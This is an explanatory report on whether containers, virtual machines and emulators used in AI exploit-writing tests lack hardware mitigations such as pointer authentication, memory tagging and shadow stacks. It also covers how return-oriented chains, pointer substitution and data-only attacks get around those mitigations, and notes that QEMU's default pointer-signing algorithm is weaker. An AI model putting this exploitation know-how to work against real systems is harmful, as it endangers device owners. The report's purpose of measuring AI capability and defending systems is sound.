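# Hardware exploit mitigations missing from emulated targets in AI exploitation tests

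## What is a hardware exploit mitigation, and what do AI exploitation tests run on?

A hardware exploit mitigation is a check inside the processor that makes a software bug harder to turn into an attack, without removing the bug. Arm's pointer authentication (PAC) stores a short cryptographic code in the unused bits of a pointer (a value that holds a memory address) and checks that code before the program uses the pointer. Arm's memory tagging (MTE) gives each 16-byte block of memory a 4-bit tag, which must match the tag in any pointer used to access it. A shadow stack, part of Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET), is a protected second copy of the addresses that a program's functions return to. Many phones and PCs now on sale have at least one of the three.

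AI developers and academic groups test whether AI agents can write exploits. An exploit is input or code that uses a bug to do something the attacker wants, such as run code or gain privileges. In most of these tests, the agents attack containers, virtual machines and emulators rather than phones or PCs. A mitigation may be missing, inactive or only roughly copied on these targets, so a success there could show less about an agent's ability than it seems to.

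### From a crash to running code

In a 2013 SoK ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues split the typical exploit of a memory bug into six steps. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert still start from this model in a later SoK on why mitigations fail.

A C program might copy an incoming message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the message's length. If the message is too long, a pointer moves past the end of the space (step 1), and the program writes through that pointer, overwriting whatever is next to the space (step 2). This is memory corruption, meaning that the program has touched memory it should not touch. The program usually crashes soon afterward because it uses the damaged data, and a crash alone gives the attacker little more than an outage.

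The hard part is step 3, where the attacker shapes the message so that the overrun changes or leaks one particular value, and can do so again at will. This limited, repeatable ability is called a primitive. A strong primitive lets the attacker write a chosen value to a chosen address. One primitive can also lead to another, because a corrupted pointer causes a new memory error when the program next uses it, and the attacker can then return to step 2 with more control. Jacobs and colleagues criticize step-by-step diagrams for hiding how often real exploits repeat this loop, first reading memory to learn its layout and then writing to it.

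To run code, the attacker usually overwrites a code pointer, such as the return address, where the program resumes after a function finishes. The attacker must know which address to write (step 4), the program must load the altered pointer and jump to that address (step 5), and the processor must run what is stored there (step 6). A data-only attack is shorter. The attacker changes data that the program relies on, such as the variable that records whether a user is an administrator, and the program then runs its usual code but produces the wrong result.

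AI tests cover different parts of this path. In ExploitGym (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), for example, the agent starts with an input that triggers the bug and must achieve code execution.

### Where a defense can interrupt it

The first mitigations were in software. A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places near the return address so the program can detect an overwrite before the function returns. Address randomization loads code and data at unpredictable places, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write at step 4. Non-executable memory stops the processor from running data as code, which blocks injected code at step 6. Attackers responded by chaining fragments of code already in the program, which is called return-oriented programming. A sandbox limits what the program can access, so an attacker who has taken it over still can't reach the rest of the system.

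Non-executable memory only partly fits that list, because it needs permission bits that the processor enforces. Programmers take it for granted because, as Jacobs and colleagues note, such basic protection has been standard on CPUs for over two decades. The newer hardware mitigations act at other points on the path. Memory tagging can stop the bad access at step 2. Shadow stacks, and pointer authentication when it covers return addresses, act at step 5, when the program is about to use the altered address. A data-only attack that changes a plain variable never reaches step 5, so a shadow stack can't stop it.

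A compiler can add a bounds check in software, but the check slows the program significantly. A processor can do comparable work with much less slowdown. This matters for adoption: *A Comprehensive and Cross-Platform Test Suite for Memory Safety* (Song, Ying and colleagues, 2021) names runtime overhead as the reason most published defenses never reached ordinary users or were turned off by default. The processor can also protect the data that a check depends on. For example, it can prevent a program from directly modifying its shadow stack, whereas a canary is stored in ordinary memory, where an attacker who can read that memory can learn its value.

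A canary is part of the program, so it works much the same on a phone, in an emulator or in a container on a rented server. A hardware mitigation also depends on the machine running the program, so moving the program to another machine can remove the protection. Jacobs and colleagues use "fragility" for a defense's tendency to fail when assumptions about its deployment no longer fully hold. A test target is a new deployment, and few designers of these mitigations had test targets in mind.

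### The four kinds of target

| Target | Processor | Operating system kernel | What determines the available hardware mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical device | Its own | Its own | The device's chip and software |
| Virtualized target | The host's real processor | Its own | The host's chip, the hypervisor, then the target's software |
| Emulated target | An imitation in software | Its own | The emulator and its settings, then the target's software |
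| Container | Whatever processor the host has | The host's | The host's chip and kernel, then the libraries in the container |

A hypervisor is a program that shares a real processor among virtual machines and controls which processor features each one can use. An emulator reproduces the effect of each instruction in software, so it can imitate an Arm phone chip on an Intel server. A container is a group of isolated processes that use the host's kernel, and it needs fewer resources than a virtual machine or an emulator. These environments can be nested, and a container on a cloud server often runs inside a virtual machine.

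QEMU can emulate a processor or use KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel, to run code on the real one, so a target that runs on QEMU isn't necessarily emulated. Wang and colleagues run their Linux kernel targets on QEMU with KVM, which makes those targets virtualized. Their other targets, ordinary programs and a browser's JavaScript engine, run in containers. With emulation, the user picks a processor type and can turn its optional features on or off individually, according to QEMU's *Arm CPU Features*.

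Testers have good reasons to avoid physical devices. An agent crashes its target repeatedly while it searches for a working exploit, and Wang and colleagues let it request a reset to a clean state at any time. Each of their 898 tasks needs a particular vulnerable version of a program or kernel, packaged so that another laboratory can repeat the test. Doing that with phones would require many handsets, each running the right old software, and someone to revive the ones that no longer start. An agent that succeeds has also taken control of a machine, so it is safest to use a disposable one with restricted connections. Avoiding physical devices limits which systems the tests cover, and Wang and colleagues list Windows, iOS and Android among those their tasks leave out.

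### Four conditions for protection

For shadow stacks on an x86 PC, the Linux kernel documentation, in *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack*, gives three requirements: hardware that supports the feature, a kernel configured for it, and libraries compiled with it. A virtualized or emulated target adds another. In order, then:

1. The processor has the mitigation.
2. The hypervisor or emulator, if there is one, exposes it to the target.
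3. The operating system enables it.
4. The program, with the libraries it loads, supports it.

These four arrived at different times. According to Corbet (2025), in *Shadow-stack control in clone3()*, the Linux kernel gained hardware shadow stacks for x86 programs in version 6.6 and for 64-bit Arm in 6.13. KVM could not offer the x86 feature to its virtual machines until version 6.18. Christopherson (2025), in *[GIT PULL] KVM*, submitted that code in September 2025 and called it work in progress "since forever". Between versions 6.6 and 6.18, an x86 virtual machine on KVM had no shadow stack, even if the host processor and the guest kernel both supported one.

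Even when KVM can expose CET to a virtual machine, doing so can cause problems. The kernel patch *[PATCH AUTOSEL 7.0-6.18] KVM* adds a switch for turning CET off in KVM. It cites a report by David Riley of lockups and of virtual machines that hung while starting Windows Server 2026. On an Intel host, disabling the two CET features in QEMU let the machine start. If an operator uses the same workaround, every exploit test on that machine runs without those features.

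Fedora, a widely used version of Linux, shows how a target can meet nearly all the conditions and still be unprotected. Intel processors from the 11th generation and AMD processors from Zen 3 onward support shadow stacks, and Fedora has compiled most of its programs for the feature since 2018. But in mid-2026, Fedora programs still ran without a shadow stack by default. The C library, which starts nearly every program, has to request the protection from the kernel, and by default it did not. Lu (2023) made this the default in *x86/cet* after finding that some programs crashed or misbehaved with CET on.

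Fedora's *F45 Change Proposal* (2026) would enable the shadow stack by default. Even then, a single library without the right marking would silently disable it for the whole program at startup. Firefox and Chrome are not yet compatible. One member of Fedora's engineering committee objected that Rust code lacked support, which would leave the package manager and probably most of the GNOME desktop unprotected. The proposers replied that they had rebuilt more than 3,500 Rust packages with a modified compiler and that the roughly 30 failures had other causes. The committee voted 8–0 for the change on 28 July 2026 but moved it to Fedora 46, on condition that the developers first fix compatibility with Nvidia's software and ready-made Python packages (amoloney, *Change*, 2026).

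Suppose that a tester builds a target from Fedora 45 on a new server. The system's processor information includes shadow stacks and the program file carries the marking, so both checks pass. But the program still runs without an active shadow stack, so there is none to stop an exploit that overwrites a return address. The tester could detect this by reading the status file that the kernel keeps for each running process, which contains the entry "shstk" when the process has an active shadow stack.

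Two containers on the same host can also differ in protection, because each brings its own C library. Many containers are built on Alpine Linux, which uses a C library called musl. In September 2026, Moeini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] x86_64*, was still proposing code to add shadow-stack support to musl.

### Absent, inactive or badly imitated

A hardware mitigation is absent when the chip lacks it or when the hypervisor or emulator hides it from the target. An Intel server running containers lacks Arm's pointer authentication and memory tagging, whatever software the containers run. Adding a missing mitigation requires different hardware or a different hypervisor or emulator.

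A mitigation is present but inactive when the processor offers it but the operating system, the libraries or the program do not use it, as with Fedora's shadow stack. A tester can often fix this with a setting change or a rebuild, so the main risk is that nobody checks. The test can still be realistic, because a Fedora PC with the same defaults has the same gap, but it poorly represents a PC whose shadow stack works.

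The hardest fault to spot is a mitigation that is active but imperfectly emulated. QEMU can emulate pointer authentication, but the standard algorithm took up to half of the emulation time, as Bouvier reported in *[PATCH v2 0/3] Change default pointer authentication algorithm on aarch64 to impdef*. QEMU's developers made a faster algorithm that lacks cryptographic strength the default. The check still runs and rejects crude forgeries, but the authentication code is now easier to forge for someone who studies how QEMU computes it. Bouvier adds in the commit message *target/arm* that the change doesn't affect virtualized targets, because they use the host processor's own algorithm.

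Virtualization has a similar problem. KVM runs most instructions on the real processor but sometimes has to emulate one. If it emulated a function's return without the shadow stack comparison, an attacker could exploit the missing check. Christopherson's code therefore makes KVM refuse to emulate the affected instructions. Song and colleagues ran into a related limit in testing, where a test program can detect that a check exists but cannot easily tell whether hardware or software performs it. A tester who sees the expected error message therefore learns little about how good the check is.

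### What would count as overstatement

The claim "AI can exploit this software" is too vague to test because finding a bug, triggering a crash, gaining an exploit primitive and running code are separate capabilities. A missing mitigation inflates results for some of these more than others. An agent can find a flaw by reading source code whatever processor the target runs on. An agent that gains control by overwriting a return address may have succeeded only because the target had no shadow stack. A shadow stack would not have stopped a data-only attack, although memory tagging might have.

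The device matters just as much. A test result that accurately reflects an AI's ability to exploit a PC with its shadow stack inactive can overstate the AI's ability to exploit a phone with pointer authentication and memory tagging active.

A result on a container, virtual machine or emulator overstates an AI agent's capability against a given device if the agent would succeed on fewer of the same bugs on the device itself, with the same time, number of attempts and definition of success. Hardware mitigations account for the part of this gap that would disappear if someone switched them off on the device and changed nothing else.

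## How do pointer authentication, shadow stacks and memory tagging stop an exploit?

Pointer authentication and shadow stacks help only against exploits that change which code a program runs, while memory tagging can also stop exploits that just change its data. Memory tagging catches some memory errors every time and others with some probability.

### How an attacker chains existing code

A program usually keeps return addresses on the stack, a region of memory that also holds each function's local variables. A return instruction sends the processor to whatever address is stored there. In return-oriented programming, the attacker overwrites the stack with a list of addresses, each pointing to a "gadget", a short fragment of the program's own code that does one small job and ends in a return instruction. That return sends the processor to the next address on the list, so the gadgets run in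 sequence as a new program.

Gadgets are easy to find. Any library the program loads can supply them, and the C library alone offers many, according to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), a guide to these defenses. On Intel processors, gadgets can also arise when the processor starts reading partway through an instruction. In an example from Intel (2020), the same bytes then form different instructions that end in a return the programmer never wrote.

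Jump-oriented programming works similarly but uses indirect jumps and calls instead of returns. An indirect jump or call takes its destination from a register or from memory. Programs routinely make them, for example when they call a function through a function pointer, which stores the function's address.

### Signing and checking a pointer

At the start of a protected function, the processor computes the authentication code from the return address, a secret key and a context value, which Arm calls a "modifier". It writes the code into the pointer's spare bits, which is called signing the pointer. Just before the function returns, the processor computes the code again and compares it with the one in the pointer. If they match, it removes the code and the function returns normally.

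The processor has five 128-bit keys: two for pointers to code, two for pointers to data and one for other values. Only the kernel and more privileged software can access the keys, so an attacker who can read all of a program's memory still won't find them. On Linux, each program gets new random keys when it starts, according to *Pointer authentication in AArch64 Linux* (Rutland, 2017).

An attacker without the key can still copy pointers that the program has already signed. Any of these would pass the check if the authentication code depended only on the address and the key, so it also depends on a context value. For return addresses, this is usually the stack pointer, which marks the current position on the stack, so a signed return address from one call normally fails in another. However, two calls at the same stack position share a context value, and an attacker could swap their return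 addresses. An option in Armv9.4 makes such swaps harder by adding the program's current position in its code to the context.

Function pointers are harder to protect. Apple's *Operating system integrity* lists the key and context value for 14 kinds of pointer and other data. Eleven of the context values include the item's location in memory, but the one for ordinary function pointers is zero. LLVM's *Pointer Authentication*, the documentation for the feature in the Clang compiler, explains that this is because C lets programs copy function pointers as plain bytes, so a signature that depended on location would become invalid when the pointer moved. An attacker who can overwrite one such pointer can therefore replace it with another signed function pointer from elsewhere in memory, and the check will pass without the attacker having to guess anything. LLVM calls this a substitution attack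 and advises programmers to give important function pointers a context value of their own.

Coverage also depends on how developers build the software. The GCC and Clang option that Arm describes signs only return addresses and is off by default. Apple's system software and built-in apps also sign function pointers and several kinds of data pointer. Two targets can therefore both have pointer authentication while only one checks an overwritten function pointer.

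Arm encoded the basic signing instructions so that older processors treat them as "do nothing", which lets the same program run on old and new chips. On a chip without pointer authentication, the program works as usual but its pointers are unprotected, so testers can miss that the protection is absent.

### What happens when the check fails

In the original Armv8.3 design, when a pointer fails its authentication check, the processor makes the pointer invalid, and the program faults only when it tries to use it. An optional extension, FPAC, makes the processor fault at the check itself.

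The difference matters because a program can often recover from an ordinary bad memory access, which may let an attacker learn whether a forged code was right without halting the program. The LLVM project calls code that allows this an authentication oracle and says such code would probably defeat pointer authentication completely. On chips without FPAC, the compiler has to add instructions that stop the program immediately when a check fails, unless the program uses the pointer straight away and cannot recover from the fault. Apple's software aborts on a failed check.

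A "signing oracle", a part of the program that signs any pointer the attacker supplies, is even worse. A compiler can create one by accident if it briefly leaves an unsigned pointer in memory before signing it. If the attacker overwrites the pointer in that time, the processor produces a valid authentication code for the attacker's address.

### The odds of guessing a code

An attacker with no suitable pointer to copy can guess the authentication code. A single guess at a b-bit code has a 2^-b chance of being right, provided that the algorithm leaks no information about the code.

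Rutland gives the size of the pointer authentication code on Linux, in bits, as 55 minus the number of address bits. With 48-bit addresses, the code is 7 bits long, so a single guess succeeds 1 time in 128, or about 0.8%. Only 7 bits are left because 48 of the pointer's 64 bits hold the address, one shows which half of the address space the pointer belongs to, and Linux keeps the top eight free for other uses, such as memory tags.

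Arm's examples give longer codes because they include those eight bits. A system with 40-bit addresses then has a 23-bit code, which gives a single guess about a 1 in 8.4 million chance of being right. A large server with 52-bit addresses has an 11-bit code, or a 1 in 2,048 chance. Rutland's formula would leave only 3 bits with 52-bit addresses, or a 1 in 8 chance. Saying that a target has pointer authentication on therefore doesn't describe it well without the address size.

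An attacker who chains gadgets has to forge every return address in the chain. With 7-bit authentication codes and no signed pointers to reuse, the chance of forging two addresses is 1 in 16,384, and the chance of forging three is about 1 in 2.1 million. Even a short code is therefore a serious obstacle to a long chain, but it protects much less against an exploit that needs only one forged pointer, especially if the attacker can restart the program and try again.

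### Shadow stacks

With a shadow stack, the processor writes the return address to both the ordinary stack and the shadow stack on each call. On return, it compares the two copies and, if they differ, raises what the Linux kernel documentation calls a control-protection fault. The check uses no secret that an attacker could guess. The attacker's list of gadget addresses is only on the ordinary stack, so the chain fails at its first return.

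Ordinary write instructions can't change the shadow stack, but software sometimes has a legitimate need to adjust it, such as when the operating system interrupts a program with a signal to tell it about an event. Linux saves the shadow stack's position in a special format when the signal arrives and verifies it when the program resumes. Another instruction can write to the shadow stack directly, but a Linux program must request permission to use it. The code that starts a program can lock these settings so that nothing changes them later.

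Such exceptions are a natural place to look for weaknesses. In *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs*, Mhassni (2026) reports for Intel that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center found weaknesses of this kind in Linux's signal handling and worked with the kernel's security team on patches.

Arm presents its shadow stack, the Guarded Control Stack, as a supplement to pointer authentication on systems where long addresses leave few bits in the pointer for the authentication code.

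### Indirect branch tracking

A shadow stack protects only returns. It doesn't catch an attacker who overwrites a function pointer, because that changes where a call goes and the call still returns normally. Intel's CET adds indirect branch tracking to the shadow stack to cover this case. The compiler puts a marker instruction at each legitimate target of an indirect jump or call, and the processor faults if the program lands anywhere else. The attacker can no longer jump into the middle of a function, where most useful gadgets are.

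The attacker can still call the wrong function, as long as that function starts with a marker. Signing the function pointer is stricter here because it checks the pointer itself, not just the destination. Arm's equivalent of Intel's markers, branch target identification (BTI), additionally distinguishes calls from other jumps. Slides by Arm (2023) present BTI as the answer to jump-oriented chains, which signed return addresses don't stop.

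Arm counted the gadgets in glibc, the C library most Linux systems use, with and without pointer authentication and BTI. Together, the two defenses removed 97.65% of the gadgets and made the code 2.9% larger, or 1.6% with newer instructions. That reduction isn't the share of exploits the defenses would stop, because a library with 10,000 gadgets would still have 235, and an exploit may need only a few.

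Operating systems use different parts of CET. The table in Mhassni shows the gaps:

| Feature | Linux kernel | Linux programs | Windows kernel | Windows programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow stack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect branch tracking | Yes | No | Software substitute | Software substitute |

A Linux kernel exploit that overwrites a return address therefore doesn't have to bypass a shadow stack, even on the newest Intel chip with every supported feature switched on, and a Linux browser exploit that overwrites a function pointer doesn't have to bypass indirect branch tracking. When a test is described as running "with CET", readers need to know whether the agent was attacking the kernel or a user-space program.

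### Why data-only attacks avoid these checks

Control-flow defenses are based on the assumption, stated by LLVM, that many bugs are useful to an attacker only for diverting the program's control flow. They don't detect attacks that exploit a bug without diverting it.

Suppose a program stores a user's role just after a buffer for incoming messages, and an overlong message changes the role from visitor to administrator. The program then calls its usual function to check the role, the function returns to its caller, and the program opens the administrator's page. Every return address matches the shadow stack, every indirect call lands on a marker, and the signed pointers still have their correct codes.

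A data-only attack works only if the program's own code does something useful to the attacker when it reads the altered data. The attacker must also find that data and reach it with the available primitive, which not every bug allows. An operating system kernel, though, holds plenty of data worth changing. Page tables, for example, set which parts of memory a program can read, write or run. An attacker who changes them may be able to run new code, so an exploit can begin as a data-only attack and end with code execution.

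Programmers can also sign data. The hardware has keys for data pointers and can compute a code for any value, which lets a program check later whether the value has changed. Clang leaves ordinary data pointers unsigned by default. The LLVM project argues that using signing to detect data corruption in general is infeasible, and that trying would add far more overhead than protecting code pointers. Developers can still mark individual pointers for protection, but they have to decide in advance which data an attacker would want.

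Unsigned data pointers also let an attacker misuse signed function pointers. A C++ object typically holds a pointer to a table of its functions. If that pointer is unsigned, an attacker can redirect it to a different table whose signed entries also pass the check, and the program then calls the wrong function. Apple signs the pointers to these tables too, which makes the redirection much harder.

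### Tagging memory and checking each access

Suppose a program on a system with memory tagging requests 40 bytes. The allocator, which hands out memory, works in 16-byte units, so it reserves three units, or 48 bytes. It picks a 4-bit tag, say 9, sets that tag on all three units and returns a pointer with 9 in its upper bits. When the program reads or writes through this pointer, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag. If the program runs past the 48th byte into a block with tag 2, the tags differ and the check fails.

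The same check catches a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after freeing it. The attacker usually tries to get the allocator to reuse the memory for something valuable, then reach it through the old pointer. With tagging, the allocator changes the memory's tag when it frees the block or hands it out again. The old pointer still has tag 9, so an access through it normally fails.

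The memory tagging check works the same way whatever data the attacker is trying to change. If the user's role from the earlier example is in a separate block with a different tag, the check stops the overflow just as it would stop one aimed at a function pointer. But if the role and the message buffer are fields of the same record, they share a block and a tag, so the check doesn't detect the overflow.

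The main gap in memory tagging is that it misses errors inside a single block. The 16-byte units leave a smaller gap. In the example, the program can write 8 bytes more than it asked for without failing a check. Those bytes are usually empty padding, so this gap matters more for finding bugs than for stopping exploits. *NanoTag* (2025) examined Google's Pixel 8, the first production device with MTE, and found that it detects errors less precisely than AddressSanitizer, a slower software checker, mainly because of the 16-byte units. The NanoTag system adds a tripwire to catch overflows within a unit.

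Coverage again depends on the software. According to Arm's white paper on memory tagging, a system can tag the heap, the memory that programs request as they run, with changes only to the kernel and the C library. To tag the stack, developers must recompile each program. Tagging only the heap won't detect an overflow from a local variable into a return address, which a shadow stack would catch when the function returns. Arm also says that the design assumes an attacker hasn't taken control of the stack pointer, and for this reason recommends combining tagging with pointer authentication and BTI.

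Intel and AMD announced memory tagging for x86 processors in October 2025. As of July 2026, Mhassni expected the full specification later that year. Until chips with the feature ship, Intel and AMD PCs have CET to protect against diverted control flow but no memory tagging to protect against data-only attacks.

### The odds that a bad access passes

A 4-bit tag has 16 possible values. If the allocator chooses tags uniformly at random, a stray pointer's tag will match the tag of the memory it reaches 1 time in 16 (6.25%), and the bad access will pass the check. Arm lists two of the values as reserved. If the allocator chooses among the other 14, the chance rises to 1 in 14, or about 7.1%.

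An allocator can keep the most common error, a sequential overflow, from reaching the next block by never giving two neighboring blocks the same tag. A program that writes past the end of a block one byte after another always reaches the next block first, and the different tag makes that write fail. This lowers the overflow's chance of reaching the neighbor from 1 in 16 to zero, however many times the attacker tries.

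An allocator could ensure that neighboring blocks have different tags by alternating between odd and even tags. Each block then has only eight possible tags, so an access that skips the neighbor and lands on a block with the same parity passes the check 1 time in 8. The average over all blocks is still 1 in 16, because half of them never match. But an attacker who can choose how far to jump can target the other half and get twice the usual odds. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile because the scheme guarantees protection against sequential overflows, which are so common.

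Whether memory tagging catches a use-after-free depends on how the allocator chooses tags and how often the memory's tag has changed. If the allocator picks each new tag at random, it repeats the old one 1 time in 16. If it always avoids the current tag, the old pointer is certain to fail after the first change, but has a 1 in 15 chance of matching after the second.

These odds multiply only when the bad accesses are unrelated, so two such accesses both pass 1 time in 256. An exploit often uses the same pointer to reach the same block repeatedly, and one lucky match then covers all of those accesses. All these figures also assume that the attacker doesn't know the tags. An attacker who learns them, perhaps through a side channel, can wait for a match or put the right tag into a forged pointer.

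### Immediate and delayed reports

When a tag check fails in synchronous mode, the processor raises an exception at the instruction that made the bad access. In asynchronous mode, it records the failure in a status register and lets the program continue until the operating system checks the register, for example when the program next enters the kernel. Android Open Source Project documentation also lists a third, "asymmetric" mode.

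Asynchronous mode reports a bad access only after it has succeeded, and that short delay may be enough for an exploit that needs only one or two writes. But it slows programs less than synchronous mode, whose slowdown Arm describes as acceptable in development but too high for deployment. In its white paper, Arm suggests asynchronous checks for most released software and synchronous checks for valuable targets such as processes that store cryptographic keys. Apple rejected asynchronous mode because of the delay.

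The operating system can also either end the program when a check fails or log the error and let the program continue, which Arm recommends while developers are testing a product. The hardware also has a setting that ignores failed checks. A test target can therefore have memory tagging in the processor, tag every block and log errors, but still let an exploit run to the end.

### What Memory Integrity Enforcement adds

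Apple concluded that the original MTE was too weak to serve as a real-time defense. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how the company worked with Arm on an improved version, Enhanced MTE (EMTE), and built a larger system around it. That system, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), combines allocators that sort memory by type, EMTE in synchronous mode, and measures to keep the tags secret.

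An attacker exploiting an overflow or a use-after-free bug typically tries to make the program treat one kind of data as another, such as text as a structure full of pointers. Apple's allocators, which are software, group data by type and keep the groups on separate memory pages, so freed memory tends to be reused for the same kind of data. They can't separate two items within the same group, because pages on iOS are 16 KB and most items are far smaller. Apple therefore uses EMTE's memory tags mainly for small blocks that the allocators can't protect alone, which also reduces the overhead of synchronous checking.

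Under the original MTE, the processor doesn't check accesses to untagged memory, such as global variables. An attacker with an overflow in tagged memory could therefore avoid the check by targeting untagged memory. EMTE closes this hole because accessing untagged memory from a tagged region requires knowing that region's tag.

The remaining measures protect the tags. The part of the system that guards the page tables also guards the tag storage, even if an attacker has compromised the kernel. The allocator often restarts its random number generator so that attackers can't predict the next tag. Apple also designed the chip so that tag values don't affect speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. Speculative execution can leak secrets through timing.

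MIE covers the kernel and more than 70 system processes on the iPhone 17 models and iPhone Air. Third-party developers can turn on EMTE for their own apps. An exploit against an app without it will face weaker protection until it tries to attack the system.

The table sets out what each mechanism does when it is active and works as designed.

| Mechanism | Blocks | Makes less likely | Does not touch |
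|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer authentication | Nothing with certainty | Forged return addresses, and forged function pointers if the compiler signs them | Swaps between pointers with the same key and context value; data-only attacks on unsigned data |
| Shadow stack | Altered return addresses | – | Altered function pointers; data-only attacks |
| Indirect branch tracking | Indirect jumps and calls to unmarked code | Jump-oriented chains that use only marked code | Altered return addresses; calls to a wrong but marked function; data-only attacks |
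| Memory tagging, synchronous | Sequential overflows into a neighbor with a different tag, including data-only attacks | Use of freed memory; accesses to distant blocks | Errors inside one block; untagged memory; bugs that involve no bad memory access |
| MIE | The same overflows in the memory it tags | Use of freed memory; confusion between types of data; escapes into untagged memory | Errors inside one block; bugs that involve no bad memory access |

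The last entry for tagging and MIE is easy to overlook. If a program fails to require a password, every memory access is legitimate, so no hardware mitigation in the table affects the result.

### Apple's tests against past exploits

Apple's offensive research team attacked the design of MIE from 2020 to 2025, first in theory, then in simulated environments and finally on prototype hardware. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used against Apple's systems so that they would work on systems with MIE. In an exploit chain, each exploit gives the attacker the access needed for the next. Because attackers would adapt to the new defenses, the team also chose recent vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to survive MIE and listed every way to exploit them.

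The team could not rebuild any of the chains, even with new bugs swapped in. Apple's chart of six real chains marks the steps where the allocators, EMTE or both stop the attack. Some memory corruption remained possible, but Apple calls it too unreliable to support a working exploit. Apple also acknowledges that MIE does not always stop overflows inside a single block, but says such bugs are extremely rare.

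This is good evidence that MIE breaks the techniques behind those chains. The chains weren't easy targets, since they came from commercial spyware makers, who spend millions of dollars on a chain. The evidence is weaker about what a new attacker could do, because Apple was testing its own product, chose the chains and the bugs, and gives no success rate for the effects it calls unreliable. A failure to rebuild an exploit also shows only that one team didn't find a way in the time it had.

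The result also reflects Apple's typed allocators, which Apple introduced in iOS 15 and iOS 17 and which run on iPhones without EMTE. Some of the steps in Apple's chart would therefore fail on an older phone too. To isolate the effect of the tags, the team would have to repeat the attacks with EMTE off and the allocators still in place, and Apple reports no such comparison.

### Similar defenses for page tables and read-only memory

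Apple's chips have other protections that limit what an attacker can do after corrupting memory. Kernel Integrity Protection makes the memory controller block all writes to the kernel's code after the system starts. The Secure Page Table Monitor, on A15, M2 and later chips, controls changes to the page tables. It runs with more privilege than the kernel, so an attacker who can write to kernel memory still can't alter the page tables directly. Older chips have a similar feature, the Page Protection Layer.

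These defenses support the other mechanisms. Pointer authentication, for example, assumes that the attacker can't make read-only memory writable or add new code to the program. According to LLVM, an attacker who can do either may be able to sign pointers at will. On iPhones and iPads, Apple's page-table protections also let the system run only signed and trusted code. Macs lack this restriction because macOS has to run any code the user chooses.

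Page-table protection is one of the few hardware defenses aimed directly at data-only attacks, but it protects only the page tables. This would stop an attacker from making a protected page writable. The user's role in the earlier example would still be exposed, however, because it is stored in memory that the program must be able to change.

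## Which of these mitigations work inside emulators, virtual machines and containers?

In pure emulation, QEMU can reproduce pointer authentication and memory tagging but apparently not Intel's shadow stack. With KVM, a virtual machine can have whichever of the three the host's chip has, although only recent versions provide the shadow stack. A Docker container's protection depends on the host and the libraries in the container. There is much less public documentation about virtual Macs and iPhones.

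The latest version of QEMU, 11.1.0, came out on 11 August 2026 (QEMU, 2026). The table gives the version each entry is based on, which is sometimes older. The Docker column gives the Linux version where known, because Docker's own version matters little.

| Mitigation | QEMU, pure emulation | QEMU with KVM | Docker container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer authentication | Yes, if the chosen processor type has it; weaker algorithm by default (10.0.3) | Yes, if the host has it, with the host's algorithm (10.0) | Yes, if the Arm host has it and the programs use it (no version confirmed) |
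| Memory tagging | Yes, on request (current manual) | Yes, on request, if the host has it (undated code change) | Yes, if the Arm host has it and the programs use it (no version confirmed) |
| Enhanced memory tagging | Yes, on request (11.1) | Unconfirmed (11.1) | Unconfirmed (no version confirmed) |
| Intel and AMD shadow stack | Apparently not (11.0.0) | Yes, if the host has it (11.0.0 with Linux 6.18) | Yes, if the host has it and the libraries request it (Linux 6.6) |
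| Indirect branch tracking | Apparently not (11.0.0) | Yes, on Intel hosts (11.0.0 with Linux 6.18) | Not for programs (Linux as of July 2026) |

### The choice of processor in QEMU

Testers running Arm Linux in QEMU usually start with "virt", a machine type that doesn't model any real device. According to QEMU's *‘virt’ generic virtual platform (virt)*, the default processor is the Cortex-A15, a 32-bit design. To run a 64-bit system, the tester has to specify another processor type, and the mitigations the target can have depend on that choice.

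According to QEMU's *A-profile CPU architecture support*, a CPU type named after a real chip has only that chip's features. The Cortex-A72, for example, is older than pointer authentication and memory tagging, so a target that uses it has neither. The CPU type can also have fewer features than the chip, because QEMU leaves out any it doesn't yet emulate. Choosing the CPU type that matches a phone's chip therefore doesn't guarantee that the target has the phone's mitigations.

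The alternative is the "max" CPU type, which turns on nearly everything QEMU can emulate. Its features can change between QEMU versions, so two laboratories running the same command on different versions could test their agents against different processors.

With KVM, "max" instead gives the target the host's own features, because KVM runs the target on the real chip. If a tester develops a target in emulation and then switches to KVM on an Arm server for speed, the target loses pointer authentication when the server's chip lacks it, even though the command still specifies "max". Named processor types mostly don't work with KVM, so the tester can't get the feature back by choosing a newer processor.

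QEMU has a command that lists the features of a processor type, which is a quick way to catch such mistakes. The command shows only what QEMU offers the target, and the operating system and programs may still leave a listed feature unused.

### Pointer authentication with a weaker algorithm

The fast, non-cryptographic algorithm that QEMU uses by default is one of three choices. Its name in QEMU's *cpu-features.rst* is "impdef", short for "implementation defined", because Arm lets chipmakers use their own algorithm. The other two, QARMA5 and QARMA3, come from Arm's specification and have good cryptographic properties but are slow to emulate.

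The default pointer authentication algorithm depends on both the QEMU version and the machine version. When Bouvier changed the default in QEMU 10.0, he kept QARMA5 for virt machines of version 9.2 and earlier, because QEMU versions its machines so that new releases can reproduce old ones exactly. On QEMU 10.0, a "virt-9.2" machine therefore uses QARMA5, while the plain "virt" machine uses the fast algorithm. Testers can override either default with a setting.

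For most exploits, the difference shouldn't matter:

- An attacker who swaps one signed pointer for another uses a genuine code, which passes the check under any algorithm.
- A data-only attack on unsigned data never meets the check.
- An attacker who guesses blindly has about the same odds either way, provided that the fast algorithm spreads its codes evenly.

The exception is an attacker who calculates a code instead of copying or guessing it. An attacker who can read a program's memory can collect signed pointers, along with the addresses they contain and often the context values. With QARMA5, this data shouldn't help anyone sign a new address. The fast algorithm offers no such assurance, and someone who knows how it works might use the data to recover the key or predict the code for a new address. QEMU's source code is public, so an AI agent could study the algorithm or may already have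 seen it in training.

A success of that kind would not be evidence about phones. It would be easy to recognize, because the exploit would have to include the calculation. A tester can run the exploit again with QARMA5, which takes longer but removes the weakness. A given phone may use an algorithm other than QARMA5, but an exploit that works against both QARMA5 and the fast algorithm probably doesn't depend on the mathematics of either.

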